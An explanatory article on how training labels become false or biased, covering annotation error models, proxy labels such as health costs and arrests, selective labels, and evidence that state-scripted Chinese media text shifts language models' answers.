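# Detecting and correcting false or institutionally biased labels in AI training data

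## What makes a training label false or biased?

A training label is the answer attached to an example that a machine-learning model learns from, such as "pneumonia" on a chest X-ray, "spam" on an email, or "reoffended" on a court record. The model learns to reproduce the labels and has no other access to the facts behind them. Some labels are wrong by accident, because a tired annotator clicked the wrong box. Others are wrong in a consistent direction because of the institution that produced them, such as a police force that patrols some streets more than others or a ministry that publishes a self-serving account of events.

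### How a model learns from labels

The simplest case is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Its developers collect pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is an input, such as an X-ray image, and $y_i$ is its label. The model estimates the label from the image. A loss function measures the gap between the estimate and the label, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until the total loss over the dataset is small. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which describes supervised learning in this way, calls $y_i$ the "true label", but the procedure doesn't check whether the label matches the patient's condition. Developers do test the finished model on examples that they held back, but those examples usually come from the same source as the training data. A systematic mistake in the training labels is therefore usually in the test labels too,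 and a model that repeats it still scores well.

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns from text that nobody has labelled, which can reach trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the token that actually comes next serves as the label. If the text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", then "Sydney" is the label after "is", and training raises the probability of that word in that place. The label accurately records what the sentence says, even though the sentence is false. Whether a pretraining label counts as false therefore depends on what the developer wants the model to learn, and a developer who only wants to model how people write would not count this one as false.

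Next, the pretrained model is fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller, more specific dataset, often of questions with good answers. A chatbot then also learns from ratings. It produces several responses to a request, people compare them, and the record of which response each rater preferred is the preference data. A second model, the reward model, learns from this data to predict the preferred response, and its scores are then used to train the chatbot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the standard sequence and adds that companies repeat it. Sometimes another AI model compares the responses, and in mathematics or programming an automatic checker can replace the rater. In the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists public internet text among the training data and mentions crowd workers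 who do "preference selection".

As with text, a rating can accurately record a person's judgment even when that judgment is wrong. There may be no dispute that a rater chose response A, but the developer wants to know whether A was the better answer.

### The label and the target

The target is the quantity or fact that a label is supposed to record. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write $Y^*$ for the unobserved target and $Y$ for the label that stands in for it. They treat the label as a measurement of the target, which can be wrong like any other measurement. For example, an employer who wants to predict job performance has supervisors' reviews as labels, and a court that wants to predict reoffending has records of re-arrest.

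Survey researchers have long described such gaps as a true value plus an error, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, carry the idea over to annotation. In their model the label that annotator $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ is

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \epsilon_{ijt}, \qquad \epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ the annotator's stable habits and $\sigma_{ijt}$ whatever happened that day, such as fatigue. They tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, and had returned two months later to judge the pooled answers again. Measured against the consensus label, the mistakes clustered. Their frequency varied most from item to item (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the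 log-odds scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least between rounds (0.22). The odds of a mistake were about nine times as high on ambiguous items, though that figure deserves some discount, because the team derived its measure of ambiguity from the annotations themselves.

When labels are categories, an error can be treated as a flip from the true category to another. Let $y$ be the true value, $\tilde{y}$ the recorded label, $g$ the group, topic or source to which the example belongs, and $x$ the example's other features. The error process is then the probability $P(\tilde{y} \mid y, g, x)$, and kinds of error differ in which of $y$, $g$ and $x$ affect it. *Fair-OBNC* (2024), a paper on correcting labels, distinguishes errors that are equally likely for every example, errors whose probability depends on the true class (such as those of a medical test that often misses sick people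 but rarely flags healthy ones), and errors whose probability also depends on other features of the example, including the person's group.

A random label error is a wrong label whose direction does not depend on the group, topic or source. Label bias is error in a consistent direction for some group, topic or source. It needs a definition because the meaning of "bias" has drifted. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,520 articles by topic and found conceptions of bias that barely overlap, with some researchers treating it as a statistical parameter to tune and others as a social harm. Epidemiologists have tidier terms, calling an error "non-differential" if it is equally likely in the groups being compared and "differential" if it is not.

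### Slips, official claims, proxies and contested claims

Chew and colleagues give an example of a careless mistake. An annotator marks the statement "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true on one occasion and false on the next. The second label is false in a clear sense, because it contradicts a settled fact that anyone can look up.

An official claim is a statement that a government or other authority issues as true, whether or not it is. From 1943 until 1990, the Soviet government maintained that German troops had murdered the Polish officers whose bodies lay in the forest at Katyn. The Soviet secret police had shot them in 1940, as Moscow admitted in April 1990. A label taken from the Soviet account in 1970 was false in the same sense as the label about Venus, regardless of the government's authority or how many Soviet reference works agreed. The statement "the Soviet government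 said that German troops were responsible" was true throughout, but a dataset that drops the attribution and keeps only "German troops were responsible" contains a false statement. Such claims can reach language models through state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government has scripted or selected. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) documents this route.

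A proxy label is a measurable stand-in for the target. The usual example is arrest, which can be recorded accurately but is wrong when read as a record of an offence. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) examines how uneven policing affects such labels. If two people have the same number of past arrests and neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, the one living in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer offences to build up the same record there. Yet that person is more likely to be arrested again. In the paper's simulations, a model given the neighbourhood predicted arrests better than a model without it, but predicted offending worse when neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour. The offending had to be simulated because nobody observes it directly.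 The paper also proves that if the proxy differs from the target only by independent random noise, extra information generally improves predictions of both.

*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) accepts that every label is a proxy in a broad sense, since no measured variable is identical to what it stands for. But it reserves the word for cases in which the label and target are different kinds of property, as when the cost of care stands in for the severity of illness. This narrower use is worth keeping because a better choice of label can remove that mismatch. Calling a proxy "false" makes sense once someone has named the target. For example, if the target is whether a person committed an offence, there is a correct answer, though usually nobody can check it.

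A contested claim is one on which informed parties disagree and which no agreed test has settled. In an illustration by Chew and colleagues, two annotators each judge twice whether the remark "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. One says yes both times and the other says no both times, each by a consistent standard. The model then needs a separate truth for each annotator, $\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is that person's settled reading of the item. Calling such a label "false" has a clear meaning only if the label misreports what the annotator thinks, for instance through inattention. Other contested claims do have an answer, but the available evidence does not yet establish it. A label on one of these claims can be false, but no one can yet show whether it is.

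Even with the same annotations, the choice of reference changes how much measured error varies between items and between annotators. When Chew and colleagues reanalyzed the sentence pairs, counting as errors only the labels that the annotator later rejected, variation between items nearly vanished (0.05) and variation between annotators dominated (1.19). With only four annotators, the second estimate is imprecise.

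### Why the total error rate says little about the harm

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 500 patients each, and 100 people in each group are ill, a true rate of 20%. The table compares two ways the records might be wrong.

| Records | Group 1 shown as ill | Group 2 shown as ill | Wrong labels overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) | 0% |
| 10% of all labels flip at random | 130 (26%) | 130 (26%) | 10% |
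| 40 ill patients in group 2 recorded as healthy | 100 (20%) | 60 (12%) | 4% |

Random flips label 10 of each group's 100 ill patients as healthy and 40 of its 400 healthy patients as ill, so 130 patients in each group are labelled ill. Both rates are too high by the same amount, so comparing them still correctly shows that the groups are equally ill. With the 40 missed patients in group 2, the records contain fewer than half as many errors but show a false difference of eight percentage points. A hospital that allocated treatment places according to these labels would give group 2 sixty places for every hundred it gave group 1.

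The recorded rate of illness is $p(1-m) + (1-p)f$, where $p$ is the true rate, $m$ is the share of ill people whom the records miss and $f$ is the share of healthy people whom they wrongly mark as ill. Random flipping sets $m = f = 0.1$ in every group, while the second error sets $m = 0.4$ and $f = 0$ in one group only. If the groups' true rates had differed, at 20% and 30%, random flipping would have produced recorded rates of 26% and 34%, shrinking the gap from ten points to eight without changing its direction. Non-differential error usually shrinks gaps in this way, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*. Differential error can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is.

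Random error can therefore still cause harm. A planner who needs to know how many beds to order gets 130 per group instead of 100. *RoB-SPEO*, a tool for judging studies of how common workplace hazards are, warns that an error shared equally by all groups still distorts prevalence estimates. The distortion is greatest for rare conditions. At a true rate of 2%, the same 10% of flips produces a recorded rate of 11.6%, nearly six times the true rate. This agrees with the general result in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) that equal error rates distort more as the classes become less balanced.

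The same contrast appears in a model trained on the records. Suppose a patient has a true 70% chance of being ill. With random flips, a well-trained model learns to predict $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.7$, or 66%. This is too low, but the patient stays above a 50% cut-off, and the ranking of patients from least to most likely to be ill does not change. If the patient is in group 2 and the records are biased, the model learns to predict $0.6 \times 0.7$, or 42%, which is below the cut-off. This assumes that the model can tell the groups apart from its inputs and that the missed patients were a random draw from the ill. More data of the same kind does not help, because it only brings the model's estimate closer to 42%. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) summarises the experimental evidence in similar terms, saying that models tolerate scattered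 noise but are sensitive to label bias even at modest scales.

Labels can be biased even when most of them are correct. The biased records above are 96% correct. According to *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), researchers who ignore labelling errors can reach biased conclusions even when more than 90% of the labels are right. Fairness checks can also miss the problem, because most of them assume the training labels are correct (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, 2026). A model that copied every record in the example would show zero errors in both groups and pass any test for equal error rates, even though it missed 40 of the 100 ill patients in group 2.

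Someone who has only these records sees illness rates of 20% in group 1 and 12% in group 2, and cannot tell whether group 2 is healthier or its doctors are less thorough. Finding the error takes outside knowledge, ideally checked labels, meaning labels established independently of the process that produced the dataset. Correcting the labels is a separate task. If a follow-up study showed that the records miss 40% of the ill patients in group 2, dividing the 60 recorded cases by 0.6 would give the correct total of 100, but it would not show which 40 of the 440 patients marked healthy need a new label. Both tasks also require a decision about what counts as correct. Doctors have an agreed test for many illnesses, but for a contested claim, people have to decide whose answer will serve as the reference before anyone can count errors.

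## How do the decisions of institutions become labels?

Labels for predictions about people usually come from institutions. Insurers, police forces, courts and employers keep files on millions of cases. Developers train on these administrative records because they cost little to reuse, cover far more people than a research team could follow, and carry the authority of the body that wrote them. Often the outcome that developers want to predict isn't recorded at all. Insurers record the price of every claim and police record the date of every arrest, but nobody keeps a register of health need or of crimes committed. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) point out in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that employers never learn how a rejected applicant would have performed, so developers often train on past hiring decisions.

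The records used as labels are written by institutions for their own purposes, and only after somebody has made a decision: a patient went to a doctor, an officer stopped a car, a judge released a defendant. The label therefore reflects both that decision and what the model is meant to predict. Two people with the same illness leave different records if one of them struggles to get care. Uneven policing distorts arrest records in the same way. Sometimes the decision leaves no outcome to record, as when a bank rejects a loan applicant, who then never has the chance to repay.

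### Health-care spending as a label for need

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to identify the patients with the greatest needs. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had unusually full access to one of the most widely used products, including its inputs, scores and training label. The software used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. It automatically marked patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

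The team studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They used the patients' health records to compare the scores with how ill the patients were. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed worse health among Black patients at the same score, including more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

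The software looked fair when judged against its own label, which was cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost \$35,541 a year and White patients \$34,059. But the software could predict spending accurately and still underestimate Black patients' need, because they cost \$1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the paper discusses other possible reasons for the gap, such as transport, time off work, distrust of doctors, and doctors' own perceptions of Black patients.

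To see how much this mattered, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those marked for automatic enrolment rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real tool is unlikely to match that figure, because the simulation used illnesses from the year that the software had to predict. In a more practical test, they trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels. The table shows which patients each model placed in the top 3%.

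| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, and changed nothing else, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors' judgment had made much less difference at the hospital, where 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, compared with 18.3% in a random draw from the same score bands.

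A count of chronic conditions is also an administrative record, because it includes a condition only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients see doctors less often than they need to, the count omits some of their illness too, so the true gap was wider than the measured one.

Leaving race out of the inputs did not protect Black patients, and a larger sample of them would not have helped much if their labels still recorded spending. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of these problems in seven datasets. They removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, flipped some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and varied how easily a model could guess the group from other features. Removing people did less harm than researchers usually assume. The combination of flipped labels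 and features that revealed the group did far more. However, the experiment had to treat each dataset's original labels as correct, including those in a dataset of recidivism records.

### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

Expert judgments can have the same defect as bills. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago from work on white British patients. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. A doctor who trusts the grade will conclude that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress.

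In 2021 Obermeyer and Mullainathan, two members of the health-spending team, tested that conclusion with three other researchers by changing the label. They trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict the pain each patient had reported rather than the radiologist's grade, then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from new patients. Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than the others on the study's pain scale. Comparing patients with the same radiologist's grade reduced this gap by only 9%, to 9.7 points, while comparing patients with the same network score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points. The X-rays therefore showed signs of much of the pain that the standard grade had left unexplained.

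The network also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so it had not simply learned to recognise a patient's race. But it explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the image it used. The make-up of the training set mattered more here than the results of Ceccon and colleagues would suggest. A network trained without Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while networks trained on mixed samples of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much.

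Radiographic severity influences who gets a knee replacement. The team estimates that using the network's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify for surgery from 11% to 22%. They call this estimate speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide.

### Arrests as a label for offending

Unequal scrutiny has the opposite effect to unequal access, because the people an institution watches most have the fullest records. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) looked for this effect by comparing police drug records in Oakland, California, with estimated drug use across the city. They made the estimate by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of simulated residents who match the city's demographics. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but recorded drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters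 of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere.

They then ran these records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police forces. The algorithm would have directed patrols at Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. In a second simulation, the researchers assumed that officers find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and added those extra crimes to the data. The gap between the forecasts for the targeted places and those for other places kept growing. They wrote that such software predicts future policing rather than future crime.

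The study was a simulation and, as The Markup (2021) noted, used none of PredPol's actual predictions. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explained that the article had simplified its description of the data, which were a version of the police department's crime reports. PredPol replied in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it does not forecast drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. That reply makes the study weaker evidence about PredPol's product, but it supports the study's argument about the label.

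Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out why the loop occurs. Their model has one officer and two districts, A and B. Each day the officer goes to one district, chosen with a probability equal to its share of the crimes on record. If the officer finds a crime there, it joins the record. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the crimes recorded so far, and $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ the true chances of finding a crime on a visit. The probability that the next recorded crime comes from A is

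$$\frac{n_A\lambda_A}{n_A\lambda_A + n_B\lambda_B}$$

This probability should depend only on the true rates, but it also depends on past records. Suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, and both districts start with equal records. B then accounts for 52.4% of newly recorded crimes, which is its correct share. If B therefore gets 52.4% of the patrols, it accounts for 54.8% of the next recorded crimes, and its share keeps rising. The paper proves that in the long run all patrols go to B. If the two rates are identical, the long-run split depends on chance and the starting records, so patrols don't reliably settle at an equal split.

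Calls from residents dampen the feedback loop because residents report crime regardless of where officers are. In a simulation of the two busiest districts, based on the Oakland estimates, the busiest should have received 56.7% of the patrols. When only officers' discoveries counted, its share rose to 100%. When discoveries and residents' reports are weighted equally, the paper's formula gives it about 60%.

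Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the record by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit. If 90% of patrols go to A, the system drops 90% of the crimes that officers find there and only 10% of those they find in B. Two districts with equal crime rates then contribute equally to the record. In simulations, this brought patrols back to about the right shares. But the proof assumes that officers and residents record crime in proportion to its true rate in each district, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail where they do not.

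### Arrests compared with reported violence

Defenders of arrest data argue that police have much less discretion over violent crime than over drug crime, so arrests for violence should track offending more closely. Several validations of court risk tools have relied on arrests for violence for that reason. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang et al., 2021) tested the assumption on almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police agencies in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The files describe the offender whether or not police made an arrest, so researchers can calculate how often an offence led to one.

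| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For every offence, white offenders were more likely to be arrested. The margin was wide for robbery and assault and small for murder and rape. This suggests that police records do not always overstate offending by Black people.

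Most of the difference came from where the offences happened. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis and 54% in the Nashville area. Within each area, the rates for Black and White offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by White offenders, so its low arrest rate pulled down the statewide figure for Black offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. Both explanations may be right, and the data cannot separate them. The team's statistical estimates of the effect of race changed in size and even direction with the sample of crimes, and they drew no causal conclusion.

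A risk tool learns from these differences in arrest rates. Someone who commits an assault in Memphis is half as likely to be labelled "re-arrested" as someone who commits one in Nashville. A tool trained on both cities will underestimate reoffending among groups that are more common in Memphis, where 89% of the recorded offenders were Black. It will also underestimate the risk from sex offenders relative to people who commit assault, because few rapes lead to an arrest. A developer who assumed that police over-arrest Black people for every offence, and adjusted the labels to match, would make the violent-crime labels less accurate.

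Reported offences are themselves an imperfect benchmark. Victims reported only about two in five violent crimes to the police in 2019, according to the national survey the paper cites. Victims can also misdescribe an offender, and some agencies may leave out incidents that did not lead to an arrest.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the cases so far, each person had a record, but an institution's decision often determines whether there is an outcome to record at all. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017, with bail as their main example. A court tool predicts whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime if released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that detention hides those outcomes. The dataset contains $Y = ZY^*$, where $Y^*$ is what the defendant would do if released and $Z$ is 1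 for release and 0 for detention. $Y$ is therefore 0 both for defendants who were released and behaved well and for those who were detained, so a developer who overlooks $Z$ will label every detained defendant as safe.

Keeping only the released defendants avoids that mistake but leaves a sample that the judges chose. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this problem from experience with a small-loans company. Repayment records showed whether the model was right when it was stricter than the loan officers, but when it was more generous, there was no loan and therefore no repayment record to check.

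Suppose that loan officers approve 600 of 1,000 applicants and 90 of those default, a rate of 15%. A model would also approve 600: 450 of the same people, of whom 45 defaulted, and 150 whom the officers rejected. The model's default rate would be 7.5% if all 150 repaid and 32.5% if none did. The data therefore allow for the model halving the default rate or more than doubling it, and more records from the same officers would not narrow the range.

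A randomised trial partly solves the problem that rejected applicants' outcomes stay hidden. Ben-Michael and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), compare people who decide with AI advice and people who decide without it. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of would-be defaulters, so if one group approves fewer of them, it must have rejected more. The difference between the groups can therefore be measured without knowing the rejected applicants' outcomes. For a model that decides alone, the method gives only upper and lower limits, because some of the model's choices would match neither group's.

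A judge may see things in the courtroom that never reach the file, so detained and released defendants who look identical in the data can still differ. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives limits on the estimates in that situation. It gets exact estimates only by assuming that the recorded information accounts for who was selected and that every kind of person had some chance of selection.

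Medical researchers have known a version of this problem as verification bias since the 1980s. Doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients they already suspect of having the disease. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) studies this bias in models that predict acute heart disease from electrocardiograms. In the prediction of neurological recovery, treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' estimates of what would have happened where the outcome is unknown, and scores models separately on patients with known outcomes and those with estimated ones. The estimates are informed guesses, so they reintroduce the annotator error that observed outcomes avoid.

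Once a model makes the decisions itself, its mistakes also shape its next training set. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this situation. If a lender's model wrongly rejects everyone from some group, the lender will collect no repayments from that group, and so will have no evidence of the error. In policing, the same feedback loop instead fills the record with data from the places that the system targets.

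### When a proxy is the right label

An insurer setting next year's budget needs to know what patients will cost, and the cost label was the best one Obermeyer and colleagues tried for that purpose. The top 3% of patients by predicted cost accounted for 16.5% of spending, compared with 12.1% for the top 3% by predicted illness. A budget based on need would overstate what the insurer will pay for Black patients. Similarly, a county planning jail capacity needs a forecast of arrests, because people who are arrested take up space in the jail whether or not they are guilty.

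Obermeyer and colleagues defend the manufacturer's choice of cost as reasonable even for the care programme. The programme aimed partly to save money, sicker patients do cost more on average, and hospitals, universities and government agencies had built similar tools. The Society of Actuaries judged ten widely used products by how well they predicted cost. But total cost was a poor guide to who would benefit, because these programmes mainly prevent medical crises and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost or illness would have been closer to the programme's purpose.

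A hospital can spot such a mismatch only if it knows what the score predicts. A "risk" score could predict a large bill or a stroke. The consensus recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* call for the makers of health datasets to document who chose each label and how they produced it, and to flag proxies as labels at high risk of bias.

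## How do official claims get into the text that language models learn from?

In pretraining, the text itself supplies the labels, whereas administrative records have a separate column for the outcome. What a language model learns about a disputed event therefore depends heavily on how often the text repeats each version of it.

Suppose that a share $q$ of the documents about the Katyn massacre say that German troops shot the Polish officers, while the rest name the Soviet secret police. If the model gives the German version the probability $p$, its average loss at that point in the text is

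$$-q \log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

A language model's training loss is smallest when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. If three quarters of the documents about an event repeat the Soviet account, the model does best by giving that account a probability of 75%, whether or not the archives support it. A text written by one government office and printed in thirty newspapers counts thirty times as much as a historian's article printed once.

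Real training is less mechanical, because the surrounding words matter too. A model can learn that party newspapers blame the Germans and academic journals blame the Soviet police if the text shows which source each claim came from. Often the text doesn't show this, because developers usually train on the body of a page without its web address, and people who copy a passage often drop the byline. Waight and colleagues write that this kind of influence "severs information and opinion from their source". The language of the text nearly always survives as a clue to its source. A question in Chinese draws more on what the model learned from Chinese text, and much of the evidence about state media depends on this effect.

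Some direct evidence suggests that the balance of opinion in the text carries over to the model. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three families of models whose training data are public. They classified the stances in samples of the training text, then had the models respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the text correlated with those in the answers at 0.88, and most of the models showed this pattern before any fine-tuning. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation can't show that the text caused the answers.

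### Government scripts in Chinese web text

Waight and colleagues ran six studies, five of them on China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripts to print. Their collection of state-coordinated media contains 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had traced to central-government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine.

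The first study searched for this text in the Chinese portion of CulturaX, an open training dataset that draws on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two documents counted as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences (a cosine similarity of at least 0.2). Two research assistants read pairs just above that cut-off. One judged that 86% of the pairs contained text copied from one document to the other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

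The search matched 3.1 million of 189 million documents, or 1.64%. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The state's wording was most common on the subjects that the state most wants to control. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 3.3% to 24% matched, while the rate for football and the weather stayed near the average.

Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches include those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. Most matched pages mixed passages that followed the official wording with other text, rather than reprinting whole articles. Because the official wording had spread across the Chinese internet, a filter that blocks state outlets by address would miss most of these pages.

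Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the second study looked for evidence of state-coordinated text in what their models had memorised. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished this text from the rest of CulturaX. They gave the first ten words of each phrase to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and compared the models' continuations with the original. The models reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the endings nearly word for word, at least as often as they reproduced the endings of common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. One model, given the opening of a formula about Xi Jinping Thought, continued with the "Four Consciousnesses" and "Four Confidences", as the official text does.

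Slogans like these are so widespread that a model could learn them without being trained on state newspapers. The team therefore also tested three-sentence passages drawn at random from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed. The models had memorised some of those as well.

### What the text does to a model's answers

Finding the text in the data doesn't prove that it changes anything. For the third study, the team took Llama 2 13B, a model from Meta whose parameters anyone can download and which had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

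- scripted news;
- unscripted news from state-controlled outlets, similar to the first set in topic, year and length;
- documents from CulturaX that did not match any state-coordinated text.

Every version then went through the same English fine-tuning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each version's answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the government than those of a Llama 2 model given only the fine-tuning.

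The model retrained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer to almost 80% of questions in Chinese. Unscripted news and CulturaX documents pushed answers the same way, but less. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the one trained on 64,000 extra CulturaX documents both said yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country. The scripted and unscripted news both came from state-controlled outlets and covered similar topics, so the extra effect of the scripted articles points to the wording that the government supplied. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

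A referee for *Nature* objected that commercial models learn from a vast and varied mix of text, whereas a small model trained almost entirely on propaganda will naturally repeat it. Waight and colleagues replied that state text makes up a large share of what the Chinese web offers on sensitive subjects, and that fine-tuning came after the propaganda, so the propaganda was not the last text used in training. But they agreed that the experiment shows only a plausible mechanism, and they concede that text from late in training tends to affect a model more than earlier text, which favours their result. The effect shrank when they did the fine-tuning in Chinese instead of English. It appeared again in a newer model, Llama 3.1.

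If commercial models have learned from the same material, their answers should be more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this on GPT-3.5 with a preregistered design. The model answered 70 questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics in both languages. Nine research assistants then compared each pair of answers, translated into a single language, without knowing which prompt had produced which answer. They judged the Chinese-prompted answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

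A second version used AI judges and a different set of questions. The gap was wider in bigger models. The judges preferred the Chinese-prompted answer about China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese.

The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with real ones that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and found the same result. It took 822 questions from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Half of the Chinese-language political requests in a WildChat sample asked for text for school essays or work tasks, so a slanted answer may well end up in documents that other people read.

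These results all measure how favourable a model's answers are to a government, and a favourable answer can be true. Whether China is a democracy depends partly on what the word means, whereas the Soviet account of Katyn was false. The studies show that government wording shifts a model's answers, but they don't measure how many false official claims a model repeats.

### Thirty-seven countries and the rival explanations

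People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do, even without the Publicity Department's influence. If that fully explained the gap between the two languages, a similar gap should appear in every national language. The sixth study therefore covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their official language. Four models answered about 134 questions per country, in that language and in English, and the team compared the results with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, which Reporters Without Borders compiles.

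Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages differed little, or those in the national language were slightly less favourable.

The team tested several other explanations. To check whether models are just more positive about everything in a language such as Uzbek, they asked about the United States and China in the same languages, and the pattern did not appear. English text might also be unusually hostile to authoritarian governments, so they replaced English with Spanish and then with Chinese. The pattern held in every case except Claude Sonnet with Chinese as the comparison. It also held under five other measures of media control. Using a sample of human judgments to correct for the AI judges' errors hardly changed the fourth study's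 results.

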